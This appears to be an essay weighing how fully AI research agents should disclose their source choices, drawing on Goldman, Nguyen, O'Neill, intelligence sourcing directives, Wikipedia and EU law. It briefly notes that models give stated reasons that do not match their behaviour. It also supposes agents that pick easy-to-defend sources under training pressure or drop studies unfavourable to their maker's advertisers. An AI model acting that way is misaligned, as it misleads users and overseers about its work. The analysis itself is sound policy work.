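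Suppose a news site repeats 40% of the correct trial results it sees and 40% of the wrong ones. The ratio is 40/40 = 1, so the site's agreement adds no evidence, even though it doesn't repeat every result. Now suppose a statistician who reanalyses the trial's data would endorse a correct result 90% of the time and a wrong one 30% of the time. The ratio is 90/30 = 3, which would move odds of 4:1 to 12:1, or a probability of 92%. The statistician's agreement adds evidence, even though it also depends on the first trial, because the statistician examined that trial critically.

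Goldman suggests that a track record may be the best evidence, because novices can often check a prediction later. Few people today could work out whether Santa Fe will have a solar eclipse on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will know. Users could judge a research agent the same way if its maker published how often the agent's past conclusions matched later systematic reviews.

### Can users apply their own standards?

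A second argument concerns the user's autonomy:

1. How much evidence is enough depends partly on what a person values and stands to lose.
2. Users know this about themselves better than the agent does.
3. Users can't apply their own standard if the agent has already applied a different one and hidden the result.
4. The agent should therefore let users see the choices that depend on such a standard.

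Suppose the evidence gives the supplement an 80% chance of being safe and effective. In a simple model, taking it makes sense if that chance is higher than:

loss if it is unsafe or useless / (that loss + gain if it works)

The threshold is 50% for a healthy adult who stands to gain 10 and lose 10, and 90% for a pregnant user who stands to gain 10 and lose 90. The same evidence can therefore justify opposite decisions for these two users.

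An agent could serve both users by reporting the 80% without any details about its sources. The details matter when the agent's own standard affected what it left out. Suppose it dropped a case report of liver damage because a single case is weak evidence. That may be reasonable when the question is whether the supplement improves sleep, but a user with liver disease would want to know about the case.

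In *Transparency is Surveillance*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen is generally wary of making experts justify themselves to the public. He makes an exception for cases like this, where experts are helping people pursue their own goals, because each person is the expert on what those goals are. His example is a patient's choices about their own health. He also discusses COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will commit another crime. Its developers had to choose between different ideas of fairness, and machine-learning experts have no special authority on that choice.

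The argument does not extend to questions of fact. A user's values can settle how much risk to accept, but not whether a trial was randomized. Someone who rejects every medical journal as corrupt is making a factual claim that may be false.

A broader argument appeals to intellectual autonomy, the idea that people should be able to question what others ask them to believe. The philosopher Onora O'Neill (2002), in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, argues that well-placed trust "grows out of active inquiry rather than blind acceptance". This requires that people can trace a claim to its source and run some checks, not that they work everything out for themselves, which would be impossible. The argument therefore supports making the details available more than putting them all on the screen.

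### Would users judge the sources well?

Users may reject good sources for bad reasons. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Funding is therefore worth knowing about. But a user who ignored every company-funded trial would probably lose many sound ones, and the gap may partly reflect which drugs companies chose to test.

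Nguyen doubts that the public is good at identifying experts. He reports that juries tend to trust a show of confidence more than real expertise. Even a novice who knows all five of Goldman's kinds of evidence may need some expertise to weigh them against each other.

But hiding the funding would not make users better judges, because they would still rely on the journal's name and the quality of the writing, which can be worse guides. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people who saw sources accepted slightly more right answers. They saw links rather than reliability ratings, so the experiment did not test whether a low rating would put people off a good source.

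Disclosure can also persuade people without informing them. Li and Aral found that references raised trust even in an answer that gave the wrong advice about inflation. A page of careful-looking source assessments might also raise trust in a wrong answer.

Goldman's first kind of evidence seems especially vulnerable to this. He says that if one expert rebuts every point and the other never manages a reply, a novice can reasonably take that as a sign of greater expertise. But he warns that a quick, smooth reply may show only skill in debate. A language model can write a fluent rebuttal to almost any objection, so an agent that answers every criticism of the studies it favours gives the user little evidence that it is right, and the critics have no chance to respond.

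O'Neill objects that more information helps only if its audience can assess it. She warns that greater transparency can produce a flood of material that causes confusion "unless it can be sorted and assessed". Her 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?* gives the example of medical consent forms. Patients sign them without understanding them, which protects the hospital from liability but gives patients no better basis for trust. A log of 155 actions could similarly protect an AI company by letting it claim that it had disclosed everything.

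Simplifying the information also creates a problem, because it can treat different things as equivalent. O'Neill points out that school league tables are easy to read only because they count a top grade as the same in every subject. A single reliability score for a study relies on a similar assumption, since it combines the study's size, design and funding into one number.

Her objection therefore counts against labels such as "high-quality source", which give a user nothing to check. It favours descriptions such as "randomized trial of 120 adults, paid for by the manufacturer", which contains three facts that users can look up without knowing any statistics.

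### Can explaining a judgment distort it?

Nguyen argues that making experts explain themselves to the public can change what the experts do. His argument has four steps:

1. Public transparency requires experts to justify their actions to non-experts.
2. Non-experts can't understand or assess many of the experts' real reasons.
3. Experts therefore come under pressure to offer reasons that non-experts can understand.
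4. This pressure distorts what experts do and say.

Some expert reasoning takes years of training to follow, and some is hard to put into words at all. Nguyen gives the example of a paediatrician who can tell at a glance that a baby is ill by looking at its combination of skin tone, movement and eye contact.

One of his cases is Charity Navigator, which for much of its history rated charities mainly by the share of donations they spent on running costs. Donors found this measure easy to understand, but it pushed charities to cut staff until the charities became less effective.

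Nguyen describes three levels of distortion. The first two columns below follow his account, and the third applies it to the sleep example.

| Effect | Human experts | Research agent |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | A doctor acts on instinct, then records a reason that fits the official criteria | The agent drops a study, then gives a reason that sounds acceptable |
| Limitation | An arts funder considers only plays that will sell enough tickets, then chooses on merit | The agent considers only studies that are easy to defend, then chooses the best |
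| Guidance | The funder chooses plays because they will sell tickets | The agent chooses the largest study because size is easy to explain |

O'Neill's lectures raise only the first of these. Nguyen considers the other two worse, because they change the decision as well as the explanation. In the sleep example, an agent might cite a large trial with a poor design instead of a small, excellent one.

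The argument may not carry over to AI. An agent has no reputation or funding to protect, so the pressure would probably have to come from its training. If a company rewards its agent when users find the agent's reasons convincing, the agent could learn to choose sources that are easy to defend. This effect should be much smaller if the company only displays the reasons and never trains on users' reactions. It might not disappear, because asking a model to write reasons as it works can change which sources it chooses.

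Deception is a more immediate concern, since models already give reasons that don't match their behaviour. Asking them for reasons more often would produce more mismatches.

Nguyen accepts that transparency exposes bias and corruption, and thinks the loss of expertise should be weighed against that benefit. He doesn't conclude that experts should be free from scrutiny. Two of his distinctions suggest ways to limit the loss. He distinguishes explaining a decision to the public from explaining it to other experts, who can follow more of the real reasons. He also distinguishes examining how experts reach their decisions from examining their results. A company could, for instance, test whether its agent's conclusions match those of good systematic reviews, without requiring a reason for every study the agent drops. The results are easier to misread when the public chooses the measure, as the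 charity example shows.

### Would publishers game the criteria?

If an AI company published exactly how its agent chooses sources, website owners could change their pages to meet its criteria. The Regulatory Review's *When Algorithmic Transparency Backfires* (2026) makes this argument about algorithms in general. It recommends giving detailed information to regulators, auditors and qualified researchers, so that the criteria do not become a "public optimization roadmap".

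Changing a page so that AI systems will cite it is called generative engine optimization. *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (Zhang, He and Yao, 2026) studied the pages that ChatGPT, Google and Perplexity cited in response to 602 prompts. It gave each retrievable page an influence score based on how often, how early and in how many paragraphs the answer referred to it, and how closely the answer's wording matched the page's.

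Pages with high scores tended to be longer, with more clearly separated sections and more definitions, numbers and comparisons. Pages in a question-and-answer format scored slightly lower than other pages (0.095 against 0.101), so this popular tactic may not work.

The study does not show that publishers are rewriting their pages, or that rewriting would help. The researchers point out that headings might make a page more influential, or good pages might have more headings. Nearly half of the score comes from similar wording, which could occur because a page and an answer both used the standard terms for a topic. Showing that publishers adapt their pages would require following the same pages over time.

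Secrecy offers only partial protection, because anyone can question an agent and see which pages it cites. Zhang, He and Yao describe earlier work by Aggarwal and colleagues, who made pages more visible in AI answers under test conditions by changing the pages' content, without access to the system's internal rules.

The harm from disclosing a criterion also depends on how easily publishers can meet it without improving their work. If an agent favours pages with plenty of numbers, a publisher can add some in a few minutes. But the honest way to meet a preference for randomized trials with published data is to do better research, so disclosing a demanding criterion like this could do some good. Publishers could lie about their methods, but an agent can check some of those claims against trial registers.

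Withholding the general rules while explaining each report doesn't fully solve the problem. A publisher could request explanations for a thousand reports and work out most of the rules from them.

### Secrecy, privacy and security

AI companies have reasons to limit disclosure. Their methods for choosing sources may be trade secrets. An activity log can contain private information, especially if the agent searched the user's email or files. A detailed account of how the agent filters out malicious pages could help someone write one that gets past the filter.

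These reasons apply to different parts of the record. A list of the public web pages behind one report reveals little about how a company's ranking system works. Showing users their own private data usually harms no one else, though the company may need to remove that data before users share the report. The filtering rules are the hardest part to publish safely, and most users have little need for them.

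A company could also use secrecy to hide poor decisions. Cofone and Strandberg (2026) propose a test for when the law should require disclosure despite concerns about gaming or trade secrets. They treat this as a principal-agent problem, in which one party makes decisions for others but may put its own interests first. They look for signs of such self-interest in the kinds of errors a system makes and in how its decisions affect different groups.

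If an outside test found that an agent wrongly dropped 20% of the studies unfavourable to its maker's advertisers but only 5% of the favourable ones, an approach like Cofone and Strandberg's would treat this as a good reason to require the company to reveal more, even if the company objected that its ranking method was secret. The finding would not prove that the company intended the difference.

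The Regulatory Review suggests the US Census Bureau's research data centres as a model for especially sensitive information. Researchers there can work with restricted data in a secure setting, but the bureau does not release the data to the public.

### How do intelligence agencies and Wikipedia disclose source judgments?

US intelligence agencies have written rules for describing sources to readers who often can't check them. The rules come from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies. ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, also known as Directive 206, sets out several layers of information:

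- **Citations** identify each source that a specific judgment depends on.
- **Source descriptors** briefly describe what affects a source's quality, such as its access to the facts, its possible bias and the age of its information.
- **A source summary statement** assesses the sources together. It says which ones matter most to the main judgments and which ones conflict.

A summary for the sleep report might read: "The conclusion depends mainly on one trial of 120 adults. Three smaller trials agree, but one of them uses the same data. A trial of 240 adults found no benefit at half the dose." This takes a few seconds to read and contains much of what Goldman's novice needs.

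Directive 206 also tells analysts to avoid exhaustive lists of sources. They may add references for background, but not just to show how much research they did. An agent that listed every page it opened would be doing roughly what the directive advises against. The agencies must still keep a record of sources that could change or disappear, such as web pages, usually for at least a year.

ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (Directive 203, 2015) requires reports to acknowledge important evidence against their judgments. It also separates the likelihood of an event from the analyst's confidence in the judgment. It defines "likely" as a probability of 55% to 80%, and it bars reports from putting a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence because readers could confuse them. AI confidence labels seem to cause similar confusion, since chatbot users in the interviews disagreed about what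 a percentage meant.

The rules now extend to newer kinds of source. Federal News Network reported that a standard signed in December 2024 covers how to cite public and commercial information, including services that use AI.

Wikipedia's editors keep a public list of sources whose reliability they have repeatedly debated, and put most of them into categories such as "generally reliable", "no consensus" and "generally unreliable". Each entry has a short explanation and links to the discussions behind it. Absence from the list does not count against a source.

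| | US intelligence | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Who can see the judgments | Authorized readers | Anyone |
| What a judgment covers | A source's value for a particular report | Usually an outlet, sometimes split by subject |
| Reasons | Short description of the source | Summary with links to editors' debates |
| Ways to challenge a judgment | Internal reviews, and an ombuds office for analysts | A new public discussion |

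The intelligence approach is closer to what a user of the sleep report needs, because it explains how a source bears on a specific conclusion. But the agencies remove sourcing information before releasing a report to the public, so the rules mostly serve trained readers and don't show that ordinary users would benefit. Wikipedia shows that an institution can publish its ratings and let people argue about them, but those ratings take many volunteers a long time to produce, and an agent can't hold a public debate about each page it reads.

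Neither institution proves that disclosure leads to better decisions. The directives set out what analysts should do, but they don't show how often analysts do it or whether their readers make fewer mistakes as a result.

### Does EU law require disclosure?

Two EU laws require some companies to explain how they rank information, but it is unsettled whether either covers AI research agents' answers.

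Article 27 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms that use recommender systems to state the main criteria behind their recommendations and any options users have to change those criteria. The Act defines an online platform as a service that stores information for its users and spreads it to the public. An agent that produces private research reports does not fit that definition well.

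Article 5 of Regulation 2019/1150 requires search engines to publish the main criteria that determine their rankings and how much each one matters. The regulation defines a search engine as a service that can search, in principle, all websites and return results "in any format". This definition might include a research agent, but it is unclear whether choosing sources for a written report counts as ranking search results. The European Commission proposed repealing the regulation in November 2025, so this duty may not last.

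Article 5 also lets companies withhold their algorithms and any information that would be reasonably certain to help others deceive or harm consumers by manipulating search results.

Even if both laws apply, they require only a general description of the criteria. Neither article requires an agent to explain why it left a particular study out of a report.

### Default, on request or auditors only?

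The objections depend heavily on who receives the information. The table shows how much weight each one seems to have under three policies.

| Objection | Everything by default | Everything on request | Auditors only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users reject good sources | Strong | Moderate | Does not apply |
| Disclosure persuades without informing | Strong | Moderate, since the offer alone may reassure | Weak, though an "audited" label may persuade |
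| The audience can't assess it | Strong | Moderate | Weak, if auditors have the skill and time |
| Explaining distorts judgment | Moderate | Moderate | Weak to moderate |
| Publishers game the criteria | Strong | Strong, because publishers can ask too | Weak |
| Secrecy, privacy and security | Strong | Moderate | Weak, with secure access |

Making users ask for the details reduces how much most people have to read, but it does little to prevent gaming. It may also favour people who already know what to ask, since a user who has never heard of publication bias is unlikely to request a list of dropped studies.

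Giving only auditors access avoids most of the objections and suits material such as filtering rules and complete logs. But O'Neill warns against a system that offers "audit for the professionals, PR for the punters". The evidence that helps an auditor hold a company to account may not help a user decide whether to trust one report. Even if an auditor confirmed that an agent rarely drops important studies, the user with liver disease would still not know that it had dropped the one about liver damage.
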